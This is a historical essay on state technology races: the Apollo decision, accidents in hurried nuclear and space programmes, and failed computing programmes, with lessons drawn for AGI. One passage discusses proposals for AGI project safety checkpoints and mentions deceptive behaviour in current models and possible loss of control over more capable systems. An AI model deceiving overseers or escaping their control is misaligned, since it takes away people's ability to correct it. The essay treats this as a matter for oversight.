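Two days later, Dryden assessed the candidates on NASA's behalf in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*. He judged that the United States had no chance of being first to put a laboratory with several people in orbit, because Soviet rockets could already lift one. The Soviets could also land instruments on the Moon whenever they chose. But landing people and bringing them back would take a far larger rocket and other technology that both countries still had to develop, so the Soviet lead would matter less and American industry would have time to overtake the Soviets. Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket engineer, was more confident, and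 in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961) he gave his country "an excellent chance" of landing people first.

Dryden also estimated that NASA's existing ten-year plan, which envisaged a landing between 1970 and 1975, would cost $22.3 billion, and that aiming for 1967 would raise this to $33.7 billion, about 50% more. The landing took place in 1969, so the race may have brought it forward by only a few years. But the race could also have made a larger difference, because Eisenhower's indifference and Kennedy's caution in March suggest that the slower plan might never have received funding.

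On 28 April, Johnson (1961) told Kennedy in *Evaluation of Space Program* that a strong effort might put Americans on the Moon first, by 1966 or 1967. He argued that other countries would align themselves with the power they expected to win in the long run, and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space. He wanted a bold programme with "every practical precaution" for the crews. On 4 May, Brooks (1961), chairman of the House space committee, urged Johnson in *Recommendations re the National Space Program* to seek "unequivocal leadership". The Digital Public Library of America's *International Politics* records that on 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to fund the programme and said that no space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind".

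Both Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs seem to have mattered, since Kennedy hesitated after the flight and acted after the invasion. But the two events were only days apart, and he might have made the same decision without the invasion.

### The late and divided Soviet effort

In 1961 the Soviet Union had not committed itself to a programme to land people on the Moon, and Johnson's memorandum did not claim that it had one. The Soviet leadership ordered a landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. The United States probably helped to create its own competitor, since Apollo was probably a major reason for that order.

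The Soviet effort also lacked the unified management that NASA gave Apollo. Sergei Korolev's design bureau, which had built the Sputnik rocket, was to land a cosmonaut, while Vladimir Chelomei's rival bureau was to send a crew around the Moon without landing. In 1965 officials gave Korolev the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon too, but kept Chelomei's rocket to launch it. Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, quarrelled with Korolev about fuel and refused to build engines for the N1, the giant rocket needed for the landing. Korolev, who died in January 1966, turned to a designer of aircraft engines instead. All four N1 test flights failed between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet Union abandoned the rocket in 1974 and did not admit until the late 1980s that it had tried to land a cosmonaut on the Moon.

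### When each motive would make a state stop

A programme driven by fear should slow when the rival turns out to be weaker than feared, but the United States still built a large missile force after getting such news in September 1961. Fear of later Soviet missiles could explain some of it. But if Ellsberg is right about McNamara, that fear accounts for about 400 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and pressure from Congress and the Air Force accounts for most of the others.

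A government racing for prestige has less reason to care whether its rival is really trying, because its success will impress other countries anyway. It should also lose interest once it has clearly won or lost. Both Moon programmes fit this pattern. In 1970, the year after the first landing, NASA cancelled three of its planned missions, and the Soviet Union turned to space stations after the Americans had won. Kennedy's offers of a joint flight also make more sense if he saw the Moon as a matter of prestige. But prestige and security overlapped, since Johnson expected successes in space to win the United States allies.

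Domestic politics can keep a programme going after its original purpose has gone, or end it early. The Air Force and Congress backed the Minuteman programme. Apollo's annual funding peaked at about $3 billion in fiscal year 1966 and had fallen to about $2 billion by 1969, while the outcome was still uncertain. A government that considered the Moon vital to its security would probably not have cut spending at that point. Funding fell partly because NASA had already built most of its launch sites and factories, just as the Manhattan Project's spending fell once its plants were finished. But that does not explain why NASA decided in August 1968, almost a year before the first landing, to order no more Saturn V Moon rockets. By then the war in Vietnam and social programmes at home were competing for the same money.

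## Accident inquiries and risk decisions in rushed programmes

The formal models of a technology race assume that going faster means taking less care. Accident records can help check this assumption, because investigators sometimes work out which precaution was missing and why. A strict test requires documents showing that people skipped a particular safety measure because they were in a hurry. An accident during a race is not enough, since rockets and reactors also fail when nobody is racing.

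### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project's most serious risk decision, which did not lead to an accident, concerned whether an atomic explosion could set off a reaction throughout the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether the explosion could heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released by each fusion might then make other nuclei fuse, spreading the reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theory at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He said Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

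The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than the air's electrons lose it as X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this calculation in a classified report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first test. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the three physicists defined a "safety factor" as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production, so the reaction dies out if the factor is above 1.

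They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that the likely reactions could yield. Even so, the lowest safety factor was about 1.6, at a temperature of around 100 billion degrees, while a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. At the higher temperature, the reaction would also have needed a ball of hot air about 57 metres in radius to start. A rough calculation suggests that heating one would take about a million times the energy of the first test.

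Despite this margin, LA-602 concludes without ruling out a more complicated form of burning. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world, and it calls for further work because its argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

The missing experiments are the closest thing in this episode to a skipped safety measure. Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer had decided in 1942 that they needed experiments to confirm the atmosphere was safe. But according to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody had measured the relevant fusion rates by the time of the test in July 1945. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured them in the 1950s and found that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Haste may explain the delay, but so may Bethe's confidence that theory had already settled the question. In October 1945, while trying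 to persuade Enrico Fermi that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, Teller told him that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. Teller therefore had a reason to emphasise the earlier uncertainty.

Everyone who checked the calculation worked on the bomb, and secrecy ruled out an independent review. Bethe believed that neither his own calculations nor Konopinski's better ones ever reached Compton.

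That may help explain a disputed story about an acceptable probability of disaster. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), she reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the calculated chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that it was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up.

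Kent agrees that nobody could have derived such a figure from LA-602. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton did say something like it. If he did, he was willing to accept a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, without counting future generations. In the same interview, however, he supposedly said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The story is therefore poor evidence that fear of Germany made him accept a danger he would otherwise have refused.

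Kent's recommendation does not depend on whether the story is true. He wants society to agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone proposes an experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to help judge whether it meets that limit. Before the first atomic test, nobody had agreed on such a limit or brought in independent experts to help judge the risk.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Scientists at Los Alamos tested plutonium cores by hand, surrounding each core piece by piece with a material that reflected neutrons back inside, until it was close to a self-sustaining chain reaction. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, alone except for a guard, dropped a brick of tungsten carbide onto an assembly and received a fatal dose of radiation. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a beryllium shell slightly open above the same core when the screwdriver slipped. He died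 nine days later. The accident exposed seven other people, and the radiation may have contributed to some of their deaths years later, according to the Nuclear Museum.

*Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reproduces a statement written a week after the accident by Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room with Slotin. Another scientist had asked Slotin for a demonstration. Slotin first thought he lacked the materials, then remembered that the cores for that summer's test explosions in the Pacific were there for final checks. He offered to do it "in about two minutes". Schreiber replied that in that case he would leave, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. Schreiber was joking, since everyone trusted Slotin's judgement.

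Slotin worked quickly, but nothing in this account suggests that anyone had told him to. In *The blue flash*, Wellerstein (2016) suggests that a tighter schedule than usual and the presence of an audience may have contributed, but says that this is speculation. A table in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists the cause of both accidents as "hand stacking reflector", which describes the method but not the reason for using it.

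That reason may have been the war. According to The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016), wartime urgency had put speed ahead of safety, and scientists could modify an assembly quickly if they built it by hand. Fermi had warned Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he carried on. Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so the race may have created the practice but does not explain why the laboratory kept it.

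Malenfant blames management. The laboratory had already had three accidents since July 1945, including Daghlian's, but the only new procedure he mentions is a ban on doing hazardous experiments alone. He also thinks people had stopped taking the danger seriously because they were used to it. These are his own judgments from fifty years later, not the findings of an inquiry at the time.

### Mayak and Windscale

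The Soviet Union made the plutonium for its first bomb at Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that began operating in 1948. Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak discharged about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive liquid into the Techa river, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 people away. Later studies of residents found more leukaemia and other cancers among those with higher doses, although researchers had to reconstruct the doses decades afterwards. The government wanted a bomb as soon as possible, and the plant began production without adequate storage for its waste. Haste therefore plausibly led to the dumping, but the managers also seriously misjudged how the river would carry the contamination.

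The explosion came later, on 29 September 1957. The cooling system failed in a tank holding 70–80 tonnes of highly radioactive waste. The liquid evaporated, and the remaining dry salts heated up until they exploded. The blast released about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity (a petabecquerel is a million billion atomic decays a second). Roughly nine tenths fell close to the site, and the rest drifted for hundreds of kilometres. Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people. They recorded no immediate deaths, and nobody has a reliable count of the later ones. Soviet officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1989 that corrosion and failed monitoring equipment had led the cooling to fail. They did not mention a deadline, and by 1957 the Soviet Union had already had the bomb for eight years.

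Britain had a more definite deadline. Its leaders wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could stop them, partly because they hoped having one would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. Two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, supplied plutonium and other bomb materials.

Neutrons gradually store energy in a reactor's graphite, so the Windscale operators periodically released it by heating the core. On 8 October 1957 they thought a release was dying out too soon and heated the core a second time. Their instruments did not measure the hottest parts of the core. Metal cartridges in the core burst and caught fire, but nobody realised this until 10 October, and the operators needed another day to put the fire out. Scientists first estimated that the fire released 740 terabecquerels of iodine-131, but a reassessment in 2007 gave about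 1,800. The government destroyed milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Nobody died at the time, but estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from about 30 to 100 or more.

Sir William Penney, who led the official inquiry, concluded that the second heating was the main cause. He also criticised the instruments, the lack of detailed operating instructions and the unclear division of responsibility. He did not blame a production deadline, but he was hardly neutral, since he also ran the weapons programme that needed Windscale's output. The government published only a summary and kept his full report secret until 1988.

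Lorna Arnold, the atomic authority's official historian, later documented how pressure from the weapons programme had made the reactors less safe. To make more tritium, engineers had loaded larger rods of lithium and magnesium in less protective casings. But Penney thought the fire had more probably begun in an ordinary uranium cartridge, though he could not be certain, so the link between the new rods and the fire is only plausible.

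The same hurried programme also had filters on the reactor chimneys. The physicist Sir John Cockcroft had insisted on them after construction had begun, despite the cost and inconvenience, and in 1957 they caught much of the radioactive dust.

### The launch pad, Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The clearest case is the Soviet launch-pad disaster of 24 October 1960. Soviet leaders had only a few SS-6 missiles and were waiting for an improved one, the R-16. They wanted it to fly for the first time before 7 November, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. On 23 October, after crews had loaded its corrosive propellants, the missile developed leaks and electrical faults. Draining it would have been safer but would have caused a long delay. The managers decided to repair it on the pad while it was fully fuelled, and well over a hundred people stayed nearby.

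The next evening, with the second stage's batteries already connected, technicians reset a device that controlled the order of events in flight. This started the second-stage engine, which burned through the full tanks below it. The official commission counted 74 dead, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, who had been sitting close to the rocket. Some of the injured died later, and other counts are as high as 126.

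The commission, chaired by Leonid Brezhnev, found that the leaders of the missile test had been overconfident and had made hasty decisions without properly considering what could go wrong. This case passes the strict test because people knew the safe procedure, rejected it to save time, and died as a result. Their immediate deadline was a national holiday, although the missile was part of the race with the United States.

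The Apollo 1 fire is harder to classify. On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a spacecraft full of pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. An electrical fault, probably an arc in the wiring, started a fire that spread quickly through nylon netting and other flammable materials. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Removing it took at least 90 seconds even in the best conditions, and the crew died within a minute or so.

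The accident review board found poor design, workmanship and quality control, and said that NASA and its contractor had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". It did not name the schedule as the cause, although NASA planned to launch this crew on 21 February and was committed to a Moon landing by the end of the decade. Nobody had classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. NASA had also used pure oxygen on the ground throughout its two earlier programmes without losing a crew. It had chosen the gas partly because a single-gas system was lighter and simpler.

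NASA might have questioned these habits if it had been less hurried, and a 1965 review of the contractor had already found delays and shoddy work. But past success had made the risk seem normal, as it had at Los Alamos, and success can have that effect even without a deadline.

Three months later Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new Soviet spacecraft. The Soviet programme had flown nobody for two years while the Americans flew ten crews, and political leaders wanted a success around May Day in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. None of the spacecraft's uncrewed tests had gone fully to plan. One had ended in a fire on the launch pad, and in another the heat shield had burned through.

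After launch on 23 April 1967, one of Komarov's two solar panels failed to open and he had trouble controlling the spacecraft. He returned the next day, but the main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve tangled. The official investigation blamed the container's design. Engineers later suspected a manufacturing error that had roughened its inside walls.

The programme launched a crewed flight without first completing a successful uncrewed one, and memoirs and diaries by people involved describe political pressure to go ahead. Another test might not have saved Komarov, because the parachute had opened on the most recent test flight and a further one might have missed the fault.

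### Grading the evidence

In the table, "documented" means records link haste to a skipped measure that led to the accident. "Plausible" means a measure was missing and the programme was under pressure, but nobody has established that the pressure caused the omission or that the omission caused the accident. "Weak" means other explanations are at least as good as haste and there was no clear deadline.

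| Accident | Pressure at the time | Missing or weakened safeguard | Link to the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, August 1945 | Habits of the wartime programme; Japan had just announced its surrender | Remote handling; a second scientist present | Plausible |
| Los Alamos, May 1946 | Preparations for peacetime tests | Remote handling; a written plan | Weak |
| Mayak river dumping, 1949–1956 | First Soviet bomb | Adequate waste storage | Plausible |
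| Mayak explosion, 1957 | Continuing arms race, no known deadline | Reliable cooling and monitoring | Weak |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | Hydrogen bomb before a possible test ban | Well-placed instruments; detailed instructions; stronger casings | Plausible |
| Soviet launch pad, 1960 | New missile to fly by 7 November | Draining the missile and clearing the pad before repairs | Documented |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Moon landing by 1970; crewed launch due within weeks | Fire-resistant cabin; quick hatch; emergency crew on standby | Plausible |
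| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Return to flight; anniversary year | Successful uncrewed test | Plausible |

Only one of the eight cases is documented. Secrecy may have hidden evidence in the others, and officials who had set a deadline had little reason to blame it. Still, the famous accidents of the nuclear and space races give less direct support to the models' assumption than their reputation suggests.

### Accidents without a race, and a race without reactor accidents

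Schedules can also be dangerous when there is no close rival. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing seven people, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster, had advised against it, but their managers overruled them. The presidential commission found that NASA's attempt to reach 24 flights a year had strained the whole system. The Moon race had been over for more than a decade, but NASA's effort to show that the shuttle was a routine and economical way to reach space still put its managers under pressure.

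Chernobyl had even less to do with a race. On 26 April 1986 operators at the Soviet power station were running a safety test during the night shift because a request for more electricity had delayed it. They let the reactor become unstable, and when they tried to shut it down, a design flaw in the control rods caused the power to rise at first. About 30 people died within a few months. The best-known international forecast is up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people, while estimates for wider populations are much higher. Soviet officials first blamed the operators, but in 1992 international experts gave much more weight to the reactor's design and a poor safety culture.

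People can also misjudge a catastrophic risk when they have no wartime rival. Around 2000, physicists considered whether a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Kent points out that one group first said an upper limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and removed the phrase after he objected. The figure was a limit, not an estimate, and the physicists also had strong theoretical reasons to think the collider was safe. Even so, the limit the group called comfortable was more than thirty times higher than the one attributed to Compton in wartime.

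The American navy's reactor programme shows that people can develop a dangerous technology quickly during an arms race and keep a strong safety record. Congress authorised the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, in 1951, and it sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, saved time by building a full-sized reactor on land while shipbuilders worked on the submarine. This let his engineers find faults before a crew went to sea with the same design. He also selected officers personally, insisted on long training and replaced one submarine's sodium-cooled reactor after it proved troublesome.

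The navy says its reactors have since run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident in which released radiation harmed people or the environment. Much of the evidence is secret, and the claim doesn't cover the safety of the submarines as a whole. USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The court of inquiry thought a burst pipe had probably caused an electrical failure that shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without the power to surface. Afterwards Rickover changed the rules so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

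Soviet submariners were in the same race and fared much worse. In July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight men died within weeks from the radiation they received while improvising a replacement cooling system. By most accounts the shipyard had built K-19 in a hurry and without an adequate backup cooling system. The contrast suggests that management and the authority to reject bad work can matter as much as rivalry. But the two countries also differed in wealth and industrial quality, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one factor.

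### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The 1960 launch-pad disaster is good evidence that when a deadline makes a precaution harder to accommodate, managers who have got away with small risks drop it. *Challenger* suggests that this can happen without a foreign rival if people are afraid to miss the schedule. A race matters for safety because it creates such schedules and makes the consequences of missing them worse.

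These accidents are famous because they were serious, so they cannot show how often this happens. A later section covers statistical work on deadlines, which can avoid that problem.

The shuttle also flew far more missions than Apollo. It lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1.5 percent, while Apollo lost none in its 11 crewed flights, though it lost one on the ground. If Apollo had been as dangerous in flight as the shuttle, it would still have had about an 85 percent chance of losing no crew in 11 flights. Its record is even compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true risk of more than 20 percent per flight. The number of disasters is therefore very weak evidence about whether the racing programme was less safe.

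### When a programme can learn from an accident

Defenders of fast development can reply that programmes learn from their failures, and Apollo is their best example. The review board reported in April 1967, less than three months after the fire. Engineers then replaced most of the flammable materials, designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, and filled the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. They set fires in a full-sized mock-up to check that the changes worked. NASA accepted a long break in crewed flights to make these changes, although it still believed the Soviet Union might reach the Moon first. No Apollo astronaut died in a spacecraft after that, even when an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon in 1970.

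NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire is evidence that a government in a race can slow down for safety, but the conditions were unusually good. The three deaths were public, so NASA could neither ignore nor hide them. The damaged spacecraft was on the ground, where investigators could take it apart alongside an undamaged one. NASA also had time to change the design before it risked another crew.

Other programmes learned more slowly or not at all. Los Alamos switched to remote control for criticality experiments only after a second scientist had died in an accident with the same plutonium core. In 1983, Soviet engineers at a reactor in Lithuania noticed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power. Nobody had fixed the problem or properly warned operators by the time it destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in 1986.

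Rivals also hide their accidents from each other. Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, died in March 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich training chamber, and the Soviet government kept his death secret for 25 years. NASA might have been more careful with Apollo if it had known, but it had heard of similar fires in American test chambers and still kept pure oxygen.

Learning from an accident also requires that someone survives it and that the damage stops. The physicists of 1942 could not have set off a bomb to see whether it would ignite the atmosphere and then corrected their mistake, so they had to be right beforehand. Fortunately, they could break the question into parts that they could largely answer with known physics.

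Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that AGI may resemble that case more than Apollo, because losing control of systems more capable than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. She wants any government project to have formal checkpoints where developers must show that the next stage is safe before proceeding, and a board with the legal authority to refuse permission. She also wants technical staff to be able to dissent anonymously through a representative, and a process to resolve their complaints, not just record them.

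The accidents give some support to these proposals. In his analysis of Slotin's experiment, Schreiber counted the silence of the people in the room as agreement to the procedure, and managers at Morton Thiokol could overrule their engineers. But a checkpoint is only as good as the evidence people bring to it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests checking whether fixes for smaller failures, such as deceptive behaviour in current models, keep working as the models grow. People could learn from survivable mistakes this way, but only if the small failures resemble the large one. She also notes that scientists disagree about how hard it will be to control such systems, so there is not yet an equivalent of Bethe's calculation to check.

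## Programmes that failed or that rivals did not match

Several large state programmes missed their goals or drew a much smaller response from rivals than their promoters predicted. Three of them tried to make computers intelligent, which makes them the closest technical precedent for AGI. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both reached their goals and spurred the Soviet Union to start or expand a programme of its own, so anyone who reasons from those two cases alone will expect crash programmes to succeed and rivals to answer in kind.

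### Three attempts at intelligent computers

Japan's trade and industry ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. *Aim of the Project*, a statement by ICOT, the institute that ran the work, describes the project's central idea as "logical inference using knowledgebases". A programmer would give the computer facts and rules, and the computer would work out what followed from them. To do this quickly, it would use many processors at once.

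The United States and Britain both responded within two years.

| Programme | Goal | Budget | Rival cited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan), 1982–1992 | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | US computer makers, above all IBM | Working prototypes, little commercial use |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US), 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence, with a self-driving vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval planning system as applications | $1 billion | Japan | Faster computers and some useful software, but no general machine intelligence |
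| Alvey (Britain), 1983–1988 | A stronger computer industry, through joint research on chips, software, knowledge-based systems and user interfaces | About £350 million, of which £200 million was public money | Japan | Many joint projects, but British firms kept losing ground |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the Japanese budget. None of the three programmes was a megaproject. Strategic Computing cost about 0.002 percent of American GDP a year, roughly one two-hundredth of the share spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak.

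The American programme is the best documented, thanks to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, commissioned and then stopped funding. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had both visited Japan to judge the threat and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction. Cooper still used the threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. Many in Congress were alarmed about Japan anyway, largely because of *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. In April 1983 a senior congressional staff member told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and urged it to spend substantially more than the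 $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year.

During the missile gap, American officials were unsure how strong the Soviet Union was, whereas the officials who warned Congress about Japan privately doubted their own warning. Japan was only one reason for the programme. Roland and Shiman give as much weight to Reagan's military build-up and to Kahn's belief that the technology was ready.

### What the three programmes produced

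The Japanese engineers built their prototype, and ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* calls it the fastest machine of its kind, but few people wanted one. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that most foreign researchers admired the project's vision but thought its main failure was the lack of commercially competitive hardware. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, suggested that the hardware could not compete because, by the time engineers had finished a specialised computer, ordinary ones had improved enough to make up for its advantage.

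*Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) objects that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, only to carry out basic research for the world's benefit. But an early description of the project promised systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade, so critics had some reason to look for them. In its tenth year the project employed about 90 researchers at the institute and another 500 at contractors, and a New York Times article reproduced by Watkins credits it with training hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

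Strategic Computing had mixed results. Its speech researchers met or exceeded their targets. By late 1989 one system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, at close to normal speed. The navy received two useful planning programs. The self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant never did what DARPA had promised, though university researchers continued the work on vehicles. The programme also helped make computers with many processors practical. Roland and Shiman report claims that a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything DARPA spent on AI during Strategic Computing, but they give no calculation to support this.

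Alvey brought companies and universities together, but it did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies in the Fifth Generation project, bought 80 percent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

DARPA let Strategic Computing end quietly in June 1993, after shifting its attention to fast scientific computing, and Congress never demanded a full accounting. Britain was more open about Alvey. Its National Audit Office published a report on the programme's value for money, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988). When agencies hide their failures, later writers are left with successes such as Apollo to draw on.

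### Why money could not buy machine intelligence

Kahn's plan depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, such as "if the engine turns but will not start, check the fuel". Programmers could write one for a particular job, but nobody managed to build the general version the plan needed, which would combine several methods of reasoning and be adaptable to many jobs. Researchers also could not find a method that reliably turned camera data into a coherent picture of a scene.

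The computers came much closer to the plan, which called for ten billion instructions a second. In May 1991 an Intel machine built with DARPA's support reached 8.6 billion calculations a second, but this did not lead to machine intelligence.

Poor management is another possible explanation. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, Congress cut the budget soon afterwards to reduce the deficit, and a later manager, Jack Schwartz, reduced AI funding because he saw little promise in the field. But the Fifth Generation project kept the same research director for a decade and also fell short, which suggests that better management would not have been enough.

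Roland and Shiman think the deeper problem was that the parts did not exist yet. Apollo's managers could plan the whole spacecraft because its components existed or nearly did, whereas DARPA was trying to schedule inventions. In Levin and Maas's terms, the field had not reached the runway. In 1984 Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. Brooks had led software development for IBM's best-known mainframes, and Everett had helped to develop the American air-defence computers. Brooks instead recommended small, powerful computers, which the market was already improving.

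A larger budget would not have closed the gap in computing power either. By Berg and Ho's figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken the Intel machine more than 70 million years. Even 10,000 such machines would have needed about 7,000 years. GPT-4 is a neural network, a program loosely modelled on connections between brain cells. Similar ideas influenced Strategic Computing in the late 1980s but lost favour before it ended. Even with DARPA's full backing, its researchers could not have tested them on anything like the modern scale.

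This supports the view that a government can start a crash programme too early, but it doesn't show that today's developers are making the same mistake. They have far more computing power, and their methods already work well enough to attract paying customers.

### Leaving the race for a supersonic airliner

Governments wanted supersonic airliners partly for export sales and partly for prestige. Britain and France agreed by treaty in 1962 to build Concorde. In June 1963, a day after Pan American announced that it had taken options on Concorde, President Kennedy committed the United States to building a larger, faster aircraft. The Soviet Tu-144 flew first, on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde.

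The Soviet Union gained little from being first. On 3 June 1973 a Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show, killing all six people on board and eight on the ground. Investigators never firmly established the cause, so the crash is weak evidence that haste made the aircraft unsafe. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months, from November 1977 to June 1978, and passenger service ended soon after another Tu-144 crashed on a test flight.

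The United States had already left the race in March 1971, when Congress cut off funding. The Senate vote was 51 to 46. The government was paying most of the development costs, so opponents could stop the aircraft by defeating a budget request. They objected to the expense, the sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Roland and Shiman say the project failed in Congress because its supporters could not present it as economically or environmentally benign.

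Cooperation with France made Concorde harder for Britain to abandon. A new British government wanted to withdraw in 1964, but the treaty had no exit clause and ministers feared that France would take them to court.

The United States had spent roughly $1 billion on its supersonic airliner when Congress ended funding in 1971, and Boeing laid off thousands of workers. Supporters had warned that the country would lose its lead in civil aviation, but airlines preferred slower aircraft that were cheaper to run, above all Boeing's 747. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Congress could not be sure of this outcome when it voted, but it could see that neither Boeing nor the airlines would pay for most of the development. The United States also kept some influence over its rivals' prospects, since its 1973 ban on civil supersonic flights over its territory closed many of the most promising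 routes.

### The Soviet response to Star Wars

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, threatened the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which mattered much more to it than prestige. Some Pentagon officials did not expect the programme to work. Cooper, who handed several DARPA projects over to it, said the technologies would not succeed in his lifetime.

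Most writing about SDI relies on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws instead on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. Kataev's papers show that the Soviet Union first planned to match SDI, then turned to cheaper countermeasures, and deployed very few of them.

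Soviet leaders condemned Reagan's speech of March 1983, but their military planning hardly took it into account at first. A commission of scientists, officers and industry representatives concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still saw an opportunity, and in July 1985 it won approval for two large research programmes, one on ground-based defences and one on space weapons. The programmes were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a missile shield, with no commitment to deploy one. Many of the projects they included were older ones.

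One of these was Skif, a laser weapon for attacking satellites, which had begun in 1976. Engineers rushed to launch a test version without a working laser. By early 1987 Soviet leaders wanted an arms agreement, and officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May because of a software error, and by September work on its successor had stopped.

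In the same year, the Soviet leadership approved cheaper ways to defeat an American shield. Engineers could shorten a missile's engine burn time, spin the missile to spread a laser's heat, add decoys or attack the shield's satellites. The Soviet Union planned to use the missile measures if arms talks failed or the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, but it never deployed them. It brought an improved anti-satellite system into service in April 1991, and Russia retired it two years later.

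Podvig finds no evidence that the Soviet response to SDI added substantially to military spending, because the expensive projects already existed and most of the new ones stayed on paper. This finding conflicts with the view of some historians that SDI forced the Soviet Union into an economic contest it could not win. The documents are strong evidence that Moscow did not build a matching system. They come mainly from one official's collection, so they reveal less about how SDI affected the leaders' private thinking. Podvig thinks the two countries would have entered another round of the arms race if they had not begun serious talks, whether or not SDI's technology worked.

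### What kept these races from growing, and what could be checked for AGI

Doubts about feasibility helped to restrain the Soviet leadership, but similar doubts about the Fifth Generation project did not restrain DARPA. Cooper was seeking funding, so he left his doubts out of his case for it. For AGI, governments could ask independent scientists to assess a rival's prospects and measure how much AI systems improve as developers spend more. They could not rule out that progress will later stop for lack of a necessary idea, or suddenly speed up because of a new one.

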